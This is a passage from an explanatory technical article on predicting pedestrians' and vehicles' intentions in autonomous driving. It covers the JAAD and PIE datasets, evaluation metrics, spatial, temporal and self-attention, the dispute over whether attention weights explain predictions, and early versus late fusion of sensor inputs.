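# Predicting Other Road Users' Intentions with Spatial-Temporal Attention in Autonomous Driving

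## What it means to predict a road user's intention

Intention prediction in automated driving means estimating what the people and vehicles around a car are about to do, early enough for the car to respond. This usually involves predicting whether a pedestrian will cross the road, or whether another vehicle will change lanes or turn. Researchers mostly train neural networks to do this, using recorded video or traffic data. Many of these networks rely on attention, a calculation that gives some parts of the scene and some moments more weight than others.

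A car fitted with cameras drives at 40 km/h, about 11 metres per second, in the right-hand lane of a two-lane, one-way city street. About 25 metres ahead, a woman stands at the kerb with her head turned towards the traffic. In the left-hand lane, another car drifts towards the line between the lanes. The car with the cameras, called the ego-vehicle, has to predict what the woman and the other car will do. It may need to brake for the woman or make room for the other car, or it may not need to do either.

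### From detection to planning

In a conventional system, software handles this scene in four steps. Detection finds the woman and the other car in each camera frame and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each. Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame to build a history of each road user. Prediction uses these histories to estimate what will happen over the next few seconds, and planning chooses a speed and a path. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) also places prediction between tracking and planning. The prediction module takes in laser scans, a bird's-eye view of the surroundings, and the tracked past states, which help it estimate a vehicle's speed and lane. Its forecasts let the ego-vehicle prepare for a lane change or a junction.

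Errors in detection and tracking carry over into prediction. If the tracker confuses the woman with a man walking past her, the predictor receives the history of somebody who is walking. Studies of prediction can avoid this problem by using annotated boxes, as *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did with those that came with its dataset. It ran no detector or tracker because those steps were not its subject. That is sensible when the aim is to compare predictors, but the resulting scores don't account for errors in detection and tracking.

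### Intention, action and trajectory

A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may want to cross, and that is her intention even if she then lets the traffic pass. Stepping into the road in front of the ego-vehicle is an action, and the series of positions she moves through is a trajectory. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) treats intention as a present state of mind that nobody can observe directly, and action as a future event that a camera can record. It also defines a separate task, event risk, which involves predicting how close to the centre of the ego-vehicle's view the pedestrian will end up. A crossing that finishes well to one side matters less to the driver than one that finishes straight ahead.

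The literature uses "intention prediction" and "action prediction" interchangeably. Rasouli and Kotseruba found the two terms in roughly equal numbers of papers, and with few exceptions both meant predicting the action. A recent paper, *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026), has "crossing intention" in its title, but its model predicts whether a pedestrian will start to cross between one and two seconds after the last frame, a task more accurately called crossing prediction.

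Most datasets label what a person did rather than what the person wanted, mostly for practical reasons. Anyone watching a recording can mark the frame in which a person steps off the kerb. To learn what the person wanted, researchers would have to interview people on the street and also observe what they did after the car had passed, as Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) point out in *PIE*.

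Rasouli and colleagues argue that a pedestrian's intention is worth estimating, even though a braking decision may seem to require only a prediction of what the pedestrian will do. Methods that only extrapolate movement work well once a crossing has begun or is about to, but do badly with someone who is standing still. They can also mistake a person who steps into the road to look for a bus for someone who is crossing. Action labels are also limited because whether a pedestrian crosses depends partly on what the ego-vehicle does. The pedestrian may cross if it slows down, but will probably wait if it keeps its speed. A label taken from a recording captures only the response to one driver.

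Vehicle datasets also use "intention" for a label that records what the vehicle did next. There are usually three classes: change to the left, keep the lane, and change to the right. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) defines the driver's "true intention" at a given frame as *left* if and only if a left lane change occurs within a fixed number of following frames, and as *keep* if no change occurs. A driver who has been indicating for ten seconds but can't find a gap is therefore labelled *keep* if no change occurs within that window. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) gives the model three seconds of traffic and bases the label on whether the vehicle's lane number goes up or down in the next four seconds. The drifting car on the city street would be labelled *right* if it crossed the line in time, but *keep* if its driver noticed the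 ego-vehicle and steered back.

The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines a manoeuvre as a short-term decision that serves a larger goal, and separates sideways manoeuvres, such as turning, from lengthwise ones, such as braking. Many systems first estimate which manoeuvre a car will make, such as moving right, then use that estimate to compute where the car will be.

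### The input sources

Pedestrian models draw on a fairly stable set of inputs, and each of them carries something that the others lack.

The **image crop** is a patch of the camera picture around the pedestrian, somewhat larger than her bounding box. It can show where she is looking, whether she is holding a phone and how close her feet are to the kerb. **Scene segmentation** assigns every pixel to a category such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. This keeps the scene's layout but not its appearance, so it can show open road in front of her and another person already on it.

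**Bounding boxes** represent a pedestrian with four numbers per frame, the coordinates of two opposite corners. They record movement across the image compactly, but they mix the pedestrian's movement with the car's. Even if the pedestrian stands still, the box grows and moves outwards as the ego-vehicle approaches. **Body pose** is a set of joint positions that captures stride and lean. The model of Yang and colleagues uses 18 joints, or 36 numbers per frame. A second program has to estimate the joints from the image, and it can fail. *IntFormer* (2021), which used the same pose software, notes that limbs the software cannot find appear in the data as zeros.

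**Depth** is the distance to the pedestrian, which some models use directly. A laser scanner can measure it, but a single dashboard camera cannot. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024) lists depth among the common inputs, along with optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the picture between frames. A **map** adds information the camera may miss, such as the position of lanes and bends in the road. *PePScenes* (2020) added crossing labels to nuScenes, a general driving dataset, because the existing pedestrian datasets lacked bird's-eye maps and three-dimensional positions.

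**Neighbours' motion** matters because road users react to one another. Landry and Akhloufi represent the scene as a small graph centred on the pedestrian. The other nodes are the two largest other pedestrians in the picture, the two largest vehicles, two points on the road and one on the pavement, each with its distance and angle from the central pedestrian. For vehicles on a motorway, *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025) uses up to eight surrounding vehicles. A driver with a slow lorry ahead and an empty lane to the left has a reason to change lane, but the driver's own path does not show it until the change begins.

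**Ego-vehicle speed** affects what a pedestrian will risk, and it lets a model separate the pedestrian's movement from the camera's. It needs the most care of any input because it also reflects how the human driver behaved. In the test samples that Rasouli and Kotseruba drew from the PIE dataset, the pedestrian went on to cross in 792 of the 1,002 samples in which the recording car was stationary, and in 25 of the 692 in which it was travelling at 30 km/h or more. Some of the stationary cars were waiting at a red light, and in other cases the driver had presumably stopped for the pedestrian. A model can therefore score well by learning that people cross in front of stopped cars, which is little help to a system that still has to decide whether to stop.

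### How much past, how far ahead

The observation window is the stretch of past data that a model receives. Time to event is the time between the last frame of that window and the crossing or manoeuvre. Most pedestrian studies follow the protocol in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021), which uses a window of 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds of video at 30 frames per second, and a time to event of one to two seconds. At 40 km/h the ego-vehicle covers about 6 metres during the window and another 11 to 22 metres before the event.

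The event is the moment a person starts to cross. If she never crosses, the protocol uses the last frame in which the camera can see her, as *IntFormer* explains. The researcher needs to know how the recording ends to find the event, then counts backwards from it to pick the observation window. A car in traffic cannot do that and has to produce an estimate at every moment, including the many moments when nothing is about to happen.

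Lane-change studies avoid part of this problem by fixing a prediction horizon and asking whether a lane change occurs within it. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) notes that a longer horizon gives earlier warning but more uncertainty, because the signs of a lane change are fainter when it is further in the future.

As a pedestrian gets closer to crossing, the evidence of their intention changes in kind as well as strength. *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) compared people who crossed and people who did not in the PIE recordings. Four seconds before the event, 73% of the crossers had their heads turned to the road, against 37% of the others. At that point, 38% of the crossers and 30% of the others were moving towards the road, a small difference that grew only in the last two seconds. A model that works from bounding boxes therefore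 has little evidence to use early on, when the image crop may already show a turned head. Of the 40 papers Vinkestijn and You counted, only 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and only 7 reached four seconds.

### JAAD and PIE

Two collections of dashboard video, both from York University in Toronto, underlie most of the research on crossing prediction.

The older dataset, York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset*, contains 346 clips of five to ten seconds each, filmed in North America and Europe. It has bounding boxes for 2,786 pedestrians, of whom 686 also have behaviour labels such as walking, standing or looking. Among these 686 pedestrians, 495 cross and 191 do not. JAAD has no speed data from the recording cars and only labels the driver's action as stopped, moving slowly, moving fast, slowing down or speeding up. Researchers convert these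 labels into numbers differently. For example, Yang and colleagues code slowing down as 3, while Landry and Akhloufi code it as 1.

Papers report results on two versions of JAAD. The behaviour subset contains only the 686 people with behaviour labels, 72% of whom cross. The full set adds 2,100 bystanders, all counted as not crossing, which lowers the share of crossers to 18%. The bystanders are also easier to tell apart from people who cross. *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) reports that the people with behaviour labels stood on average 6 to 20 metres from the car and the bystanders 20 to 45 metres, so on the full set a small bounding box alone is a fair sign that a person will not cross. The task is harder on the behaviour subset, where a model must predict who among the people near the road will step into it.

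York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*, released in 2019, has over six hours of continuous footage from Toronto, with labels for 1,842 pedestrians and the ego-vehicle's measured speed in every frame. To label intention, Rasouli and colleagues showed human raters short clips that stopped before the outcome and asked, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" They averaged 15 answers per clip, each on a five-point scale, to produce the label. The label records what raters believed about the pedestrian's intention, which may differ from what the pedestrian intended.

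Even so, the labels show that intention and action can differ widely. The dataset currently includes 519 people who intended to cross and did, 894 who intended to cross but did not, and 429 who did not intend to cross. Nearly two thirds of those who seemed to want to cross therefore did not do so in front of the car. Some of the 894 may have crossed elsewhere, since raters were asked about the street in general, while the action label covers only the stretch ahead of the ego-vehicle.

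JAAD also has an intention label, but it is much weaker. Annotators gave "no intention" to every bystander and "intention" to everybody else. Rasouli and Kotseruba, who helped build JAAD, left these labels out of their experiments because the labels do not reflect what pedestrians intended. Their judgement is a better guide than that of *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which names JAAD among the datasets that capture the difference between wanting to cross and crossing. That paper uses a different dataset, PSI, in which human drivers explain in words why they think a pedestrian will or will not cross.

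### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC

A crossing model normally outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns the number into "crossing" or "not crossing". Suppose a model processes 1,000 samples with about the same share of crossers as the full JAAD set. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Output "crossing" | Output "not crossing" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
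| Pedestrian crossed | 135 | 45 | 180 |
| Pedestrian did not cross | 82 | 738 | 820 |

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes*, give the four standard measures for such a table.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all outputs that are right: (135 + 738) / 1,000 = 0.87.
- **Precision** is the share of "crossing" outputs that are right: 135 / (135 + 82) = 0.62.
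- **Recall** is the share of actual crossers that the model caught: 135 / 180 = 0.75.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.62 × 0.75 / (0.62 + 0.75) = 0.68.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. A program that always printed "not crossing" would be right 820 times out of 1,000, an accuracy of 0.82, but its recall would be zero because it would miss every person who stepped into the road. For safety, the 45 missed crossers are the most worrying cell in the table. The 82 false alarms mean needless braking, which is also risky if somebody is following closely.

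A less obvious weakness of F1 is that it depends on the share of crossers in the data. Suppose the same model, which catches 75% of crossers and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others, runs on 1,000 samples with the mix of the JAAD behaviour subset, 720 crossers and 280 non-crossers. It produces 540 correct "crossing" outputs and 28 false alarms. Precision rises to 0.95 and F1 to 0.84, while accuracy drops to 0.79. Because F1 changes even when the model doesn't, an F1 score on one version of JAAD is a poor guide to the score on the other.

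AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen crosser a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. If two crossers score 0.9 and 0.4 and three non-crossers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the crosser has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Changing the share of crossers does not change AUC, as long as the individual cases are no harder or easier. But a planner has to act on some threshold, and AUC does not show how many crossers the model will miss there.

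## How spatial and temporal attention work

A crossing model first uses an image network to turn each video frame into features, which are lists of numbers that describe what the frame contains. Attention then combines the features, first within each frame and then across the observation window. Each time, it takes a weighted average, with weights that the network computes separately for each input. A final layer converts the result into a probability.

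### Spatial attention

An image network represents a picture as a coarse grid, with a list of features for each cell. In Yang and colleagues' model, the grid has 14 × 14 cells with 512 numbers in each. They average the 196 cells into a single list, so a cell covering the woman's face has the same weight as one covering the wall behind her. Their attention weights apply to moments and sources, not to places in the image, although the paper's title mentions spatio-temporal attention.

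Spatial attention replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a typical version, which they use to infer the intentions of surrounding vehicles. Let $v_t^i$ be the features of region $i$ at time $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ the memory that the network carries over from earlier frames. The network scores each region, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and adds up the weighted features:

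$$s_t^i = w_v \cdot v_t^i + w_h \cdot h_{t-1}, \qquad g_t^i = \frac{e^{s_t^i}}{\sum_j e^{s_t^j}}, \qquad z_t = \sum_i g_t^i \, v_t^i$$

The model learns $w_v$ and $w_h$ during training. Softmax raises $e$, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, if three regions of a street scene have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

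| Region | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at the kerb | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Drifting car | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Shopfront | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

A feature that responds to people near the edge of the road might have the value 0.9 for the woman's region, 0.3 for the car's and 0.1 for the shopfront. The weighted sum is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.68. A plain average would give 0.43, making the woman harder to distinguish from the background.

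Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three numbers. In the formula of Wang and colleagues, the memory term $w_h \cdot h_{t-1}$ is the same for every region in a frame, so it shifts all the scores equally and cancels out. Taken literally, the formula gives earlier frames no influence over the weights. Networks usually avoid this by passing the sum through a curved function such as tanh before computing the score, as in $u \cdot \tanh(W_v v_t^i + W_h h_{t-1})$. The memory can then change how much each feature of a region counts. For example, after several frames in which the woman's head is turned to the road, the network could put more weight on her feet.

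Some models use gates instead of softmax. *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (Li and Müller, 2025) describes P-MFNet, a network in which depth maps help set the weights on the image crop and the scene segmentation. For each cell, a small filter turns the depth features into a number between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the cell's other features by that number. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give gates of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. Gates can all be high at once, whereas under softmax the woman's region can gain weight only if another region loses some.

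### Temporal attention

Spatial attention produces one list of features per frame, so the usual 16-frame window gives 16 lists. A recurrent network processes them in order. After each list, it updates its state, which is a running summary of the frames so far. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a separate memory cell and three gates that control what enters the cell, what stays and what leaves. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) works similarly but has two gates and no separate cell. Yang and colleagues chose the GRU because it needs less computation than an LSTM.

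The simplest way to make a prediction is to use the last state and discard the rest. Temporal attention keeps the earlier states available. Yang and colleagues compare the last state, $h_e$, with each earlier state $h_s$:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(h_e^\top W_s h_s)}{\sum_{s'} \exp(h_e^\top W_s h_{s'})}, \qquad h_c = \sum_s \alpha_s h_s, \qquad \text{output} = \tanh(W_c [h_c ; h_e])$$

The learned matrix $W_s$ determines which combinations of features produce a high score. If the useful evidence is a glance at the traffic ten frames ago, training can adjust $W_s$ so that the state from that frame gets a high weight. The last formula uses the most recent state again and joins it to the weighted sum $h_c$, so this state reaches the output whatever the weights are.

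With 16 states, even a state that scores much higher than the rest gets a modest weight. If one state scores 2 and the other fifteen score 0, the first gets a weight of 0.33 and the others get about 0.04 each.

Wang and colleagues score each state by multiplying it by a learned vector, without comparing it to the current state, and then use softmax to convert the scores into weights. The score of a moment therefore depends only on the state at that moment. In the formula of Yang and colleagues, the score also depends on what the pedestrian is doing now, so the same glance can score higher or lower.

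In both versions, the weights apply to states, and each state summarizes the frames up to that point. A high weight on state 12 does not mean that frame 12 mattered, because the state also contains information from frames 1 to 11.

### Self-attention

A transformer is a network built from layers of self-attention, which compares all the frames with one another and needs no recurrent network. P-MFNet uses one for its temporal attention. The network multiplies each frame's features by three learned tables to produce three new lists: a query, a key and a value. The match between frame 16's query and frame 12's key determines how much of frame 12's value goes into the new features of frame 16. With the queries, keys and values of all the frames stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole calculation is:

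$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For 16 frames, $QK^\top$ is a 16 × 16 table of scores, and softmax turns each row into weights that add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores from growing as keys get longer. Large scores make softmax put nearly all the weight on one frame. For example, doubling the scores 2, 1 and 0 raises the largest weight from 0.67 to 0.87.

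Transformers run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own tables. P-MFNet's temporal transformer has two layers with four heads each, for a total of 2,048 attention weights per prediction about one pedestrian.

Self-attention also ignores the order of the frames. Shuffling them would not change the new features it computes for each one, so a woman stepping off the kerb would look the same as one stepping back onto it. Transformers therefore add a code for each frame's position to that frame's features.

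### Attention among neighbouring road users

To apply attention to neighbours, a model can treat the scene as a graph in which each road user is a node and an edge joins two nodes if one might influence the other. Graph attention computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each neighbour $j$ of road user $i$ and applies softmax over the neighbours only, a set written $N(i)$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i' = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j$$

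The new features $h_i'$ of the woman at the kerb would then include some information about the man waiting beside her, but none about a cyclist two streets away.

Which neighbours matter to a vehicle's path depends on the manoeuvre. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (2020) describes a model that predicts several possible paths for a vehicle, each with its own attention map. For paths that went straight, the model gave high weights to the vehicles ahead. For turns, it gave high weights to pedestrians standing at either side of the crosswalk, or to vehicles in the opposite lane that were also turning.

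*ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) applies attention to one pair of pedestrians at a time. It treats pedestrians as nodes in a graph and sorts them into two groups by the direction their heads face. Edges join people in the same group who are close together, as well as the closest pair across the two groups. Another node represents the surroundings, including the ego-vehicle's speed, and has an edge to every pedestrian. For each pair of pedestrians joined by an edge, self-attention mixes their features. A small network then outputs the probabilities that both will cross, that neither will, and that only one will.

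### Attention between sources

Attention can also weight the input sources. At each frame P-MFNet has three lists of features, one for motion, one for the close-up of the pedestrian and one for the wider scene. It scores each list $f_m$ with

$$e_m = w^\top \tanh(W f_m + b) + c$$

and then applies softmax and adds up the weighted lists. In a dark frame, for example, the weights could move from the images towards the motion data. Where in the network the sources should meet, which is the choice between early, late and hybrid fusion, is a separate question.

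P-MFNet scores each source by itself, while ADAPT, the model in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), scores the sources against one another and keeps only the strongest pairs. For each frame, ADAPT takes the image crop, a depth map of the crop, a segmentation of the whole scene and a depth map of the whole scene. One shared image network processes all four. Gates similar to P-MFNet's then combine the two crop inputs, with each input setting the weights on the other, and combine the two whole-scene inputs the same way.

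The ego-vehicle's speed, the bounding box and the body pose add another 41 numbers per frame. These go through Mamba, a network that updates a state frame by frame, as a GRU does. Mamba's update rule depends on the current input. ADAPT now has three streams for each frame, which Rahman and colleagues call local, global and motion.

Each of the three streams has a query, a key and a value, and matching every query with every key gives a 3 × 3 table of scores. In each row, ADAPT keeps the two highest scores and replaces the lowest with minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. A row with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0, while ordinary attention would give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. ADAPT then joins the three results for each frame, and a four-layer transformer combines the 16 frames into one crossing probability.

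Rahman and colleagues argue that weak pairs add noise. When they kept all nine pairs, accuracy fell by three percentage points on each of three test sets. This is thin evidence because their scores for the full model differ between tables by up to four points.

The names of ADAPT's streams are also misleading. The local stream is a weighted mix of close-up and scene features, and the global stream is their unweighted sum. A high weight on the local stream therefore does not mean the prediction relied on the pedestrian's appearance.

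### Computing cost as the window grows

Self-attention compares every frame with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of frames. The temporal attention of Yang and colleagues compares only the last state with the others, but its computation grows only in proportion to the number of frames. The table shows how many scores one attention head needs for the usual 16 frames and for four seconds of video, or 120 frames. In the last two rows, each frame has 64 regions, as in ADAPT's 8 × 8 grid.

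| What attention compares | 16 frames | 120 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Last state with each state | 16 | 120 |
| Every frame with every frame | 256 | 14,400 |
| Regions within each frame, then frames | 65,792 | 505,920 |
| Every region in every frame with every other | 1,048,576 | 58,982,400 |

The last row shows why most models process space first and then time. The computation for GRUs and Mamba also grows in proportion to the window length, but a GRU has to process the frames one after another, while a transformer can process them all at once.

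At 16 frames, temporal attention accounts for a small part of the computation. ADAPT's image network processes 64 images for each pedestrian and holds about 28 million of the model's 37.6 million parameters. Rahman and colleagues report 17 milliseconds per prediction for ADAPT and 23 milliseconds for an older model with under a million parameters, so a smaller model isn't necessarily faster. Wu and colleagues report 8 milliseconds for ESIA on their own hardware. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, which is enough time for any of these models to handle one pedestrian. Ten pedestrians would take longer than that unless the system can process them together. Methods such as Mamba, whose computation grows linearly with the number of frames, would matter more if researchers moved to windows of several seconds.

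### P-MFNet's attention maps

Attention weights are easy to extract and display, so researchers often present them as explanations of a model's predictions. Li and Müller plotted P-MFNet's temporal weights for samples from both versions of JAAD. Different heads and layers gave the most weight to different moments, but more of the weight fell on frames 12 to 16. Li and Müller conclude that the final frames hold richer cues about whether the pedestrian will cross.

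That is plausible, since the signs of a crossing get stronger as it approaches, but the network's design could produce the same pattern. P-MFNet makes its prediction from the features of the last frame only, so that frame has a special role even before training. The five frames also span just a sixth of a second, in which a pedestrian's posture hardly changes, and equal weights would give them 31% of the total. Removing frames 1 to 11 and counting how many predictions change would be a better test, but Li and Müller do not report one.

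### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had already argued about this. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks, mostly bidirectional LSTMs, with attention over the words to classify texts such as film reviews and hospital notes. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

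For the first test, they compared the ranking of words by attention weight with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in a word's input. The other used the change in the output after removing the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average τ was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for removal. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect the LSTM lowers agreement because its state at any word may contain information from all the others. The GRU states in a crossing model mix information from different frames in a similar way.

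In the second test, they shuffled the weights and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and produced practically the same score. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as hospital notes in which a few words are enough to tell whether the patient has diabetes.

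Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the results of the first test but dispute the second. They argue that a network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in arbitrary weights for one text at a time shows little about what a trained network would do. They also argue that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

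"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes its own tests, starting with whether attention matters at all. Fixing all the weights to be equal lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. The paper says of cases like the news dataset that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a much simpler network that handled each word separately. On the diabetes notes, it reached an F1 of 0.75 with these weights, 0.70 when it learned its own weights and 0.40 with equal weights. They also managed to train whole networks to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights, although the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. With these alternative weights, the simple network's F1 on the diabetes notes was only 0.50,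 and it also did badly on two of the other three datasets. The original weights therefore did contain information about which words matter.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the network reached its output. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations and agree that their own results should caution anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace were asking about faithful explanations, and they concede that gradients are also an imperfect standard. A plausible explanation may be enough for a display that reassures passengers, but an engineer investigating why a car failed to brake needs a faithful one.

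Li and Müller ran a version of the equal-weights test on P-MFNet by replacing the attention between sources with simple addition. Accuracy fell by two percentage points on both versions of JAAD, and AUC on the full set rose by one, so the weights between sources explain little of the model's performance. Li and Müller did not try the same replacement for the temporal attention behind their maps.

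### Tests on driving models

Driving researchers had doubts about raw attention maps before this debate began. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) groups the highlighted parts of an image into blobs, sets each blob's weights to zero in turn, and keeps only the blobs that affect the network's output. Some highlighted areas had no effect. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) removed parts of the scene instead, and found that the maps sometimes shifted sensibly to another cue and sometimes missed the real cause of the behaviour. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024), two models both braked correctly for a pedestrian, but only the one trained with guidance on where to put the weight produced a map that made sense.

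There are also mathematical reasons to interpret attention weights cautiously. The network computes them before the final layer chooses an outcome, so the raw weights are the same whichever outcome one wants to explain, as *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) points out. A high weight on the woman's turned head therefore does not show whether it counted for or against a prediction that she would cross. Each weight is also multiplied by a value before it enters the sum, so a frame with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 adds less than a frame with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 0.9. Several methods therefore combine the weights with values or gradients. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) does so because attention weights alone may not track the output. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*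 notes that having many heads and layers makes the weights even harder to interpret.

The most favourable evidence comes from *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022), which presents a transformer that plans the ego-vehicle's path from a list of nearby vehicles and sections of the route. The researchers concluded that its attention weights identify the most relevant vehicle, even when it is far away. To test this, they had a rule-based driver control the car while responding only to the vehicle with the highest weight, and checked how well it avoided collisions. This test shows whether the chosen vehicle matters for safe driving, but not whether it affected PlanT's own plan.

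Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this on a newer version, PlanT 2.0, in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They deleted one object at a time and measured how much the planned speed and path changed. An object counted as relevant if deleting it changed the speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. They set the thresholds this high because reordering the input list alone could cause changes almost as large. For example, the drifting car would be relevant if deleting it raised the planned speed from 8 to 11 metres per second.

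None of the three methods tested for combining the attention weights from PlanT's eight layers and eight heads reliably found all the relevant objects, and settings that found more of them also flagged more irrelevant ones. Using only the last layer, a common choice, gave the worst results. Attention identified relevant objects well on straight roads with a single lane in each direction, but less well on multi-lane roads and at junctions, where an explanation would be most useful.

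The deletion test can miss objects that matter. If two stopped cars block the lane side by side, deleting either one changes nothing, so the test counts both as irrelevant. It also counts an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second as irrelevant, although a passenger would notice the change. Some of the apparent errors in attention may therefore come from the test. PlanT is also a planner, so the result may not carry over unchanged to crossing prediction. Still, this is the most direct test of the claim on a driving model, and the result is evidence against treating a high attention weight as the cause of a decision.

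Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested with human participants whether attention maps work as explanations that increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. The maps did not, even though the study considered only tasks in which attention weights agree well with other measures of importance, the most favourable case.

ESIA instead gives each possible label for a pedestrian a penalty, which is the sum of separate terms for the person, the neighbours and the surroundings, and chooses the set of labels with the lowest total. In one PIE example with a single pedestrian, the person's own features gave a crossing probability of 0.36, and the surroundings gave 0.22. With Wu and colleagues' PIE settings, the penalty is about 4.7 for "crossing" and 1.4 for "not crossing", so the model correctly predicts that the person will not cross. Anyone can check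 how much each term contributed to these totals, but the 0.36 is harder to explain because it comes from a neural network that includes a GRU.

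## Combining the sources early or late

A crossing model that uses several sources can combine them near the input (early fusion) or near the output (late fusion). The choice affects which combinations of evidence the network can learn and what happens when a source fails.

### Four routes through the network

Suppose a model uses four sources for the woman at the kerb: the image crop, her body pose, her bounding box and the ego-vehicle's speed. An image network first turns each crop into 512 numbers, as in Yang and colleagues' model. The pose adds 36 numbers per frame, the box 4 and the speed 1.

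In **early fusion**, the model combines the data from all the sources into one list of 553 numbers per frame, and a single GRU processes the 16 lists in order. The image network processes the crop first, because pixels and a speed reading have no common format, but the sources are still combined before any processing over time.

In **late fusion**, each source has its own GRU that processes only that source. The model joins the four results just before making the prediction.

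**Hierarchical fusion** adds the sources one by one. The first GRU takes the crop features, the second takes the first one's output together with the pose, the third adds the box and the fourth adds the speed. **Hybrid fusion** mixes the two approaches. Pose, box and speed go through a similar chain, the crop goes through a separate GRU, and the model combines the two results near the end.

If each GRU outputs 256 numbers per frame, the four designs look like this:

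| Fusion type | What each GRU reads per frame | Where crop and speed first meet |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 553 | At the input |
| Late | 512; 36; 4; 1 | Just before the prediction |
| Hierarchical | 512; 256 + 36; 256 + 4; 256 + 1 | In the fourth GRU |
| Hybrid | 512 for the crop; 36, 256 + 4 and 256 + 1 for the rest | Just before the prediction |

Real models fit these labels only loosely. Li and Müller's P-MFNet combines pose, box and speed into one list per frame, as in early fusion, but processes that list and the images in separate networks before joining them, as in late fusion. Landry and Akhloufi describe TrajFusionNet, the 2025 forerunner of TrajFusionNet+, as a late-fusion model with one branch for boxes and speeds and another for images. But the image branch takes camera frames with the pedestrian's past and predicted boxes drawn on them as coloured rectangles, so its first layer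 already combines position and appearance.

### Joining features and joining scores

The term "late fusion" covers two designs. In feature-based fusion, each branch of the network outputs a list of features, and a few final layers learn to turn the joined lists into a probability. In decision-based fusion, each branch outputs its own probability, and a simple rule combines the probabilities. Bieshaar, Reitberger and colleagues (2018) use these names in *Detecting Intentions of Vulnerable Road Users Based on Collective Intelligence*.

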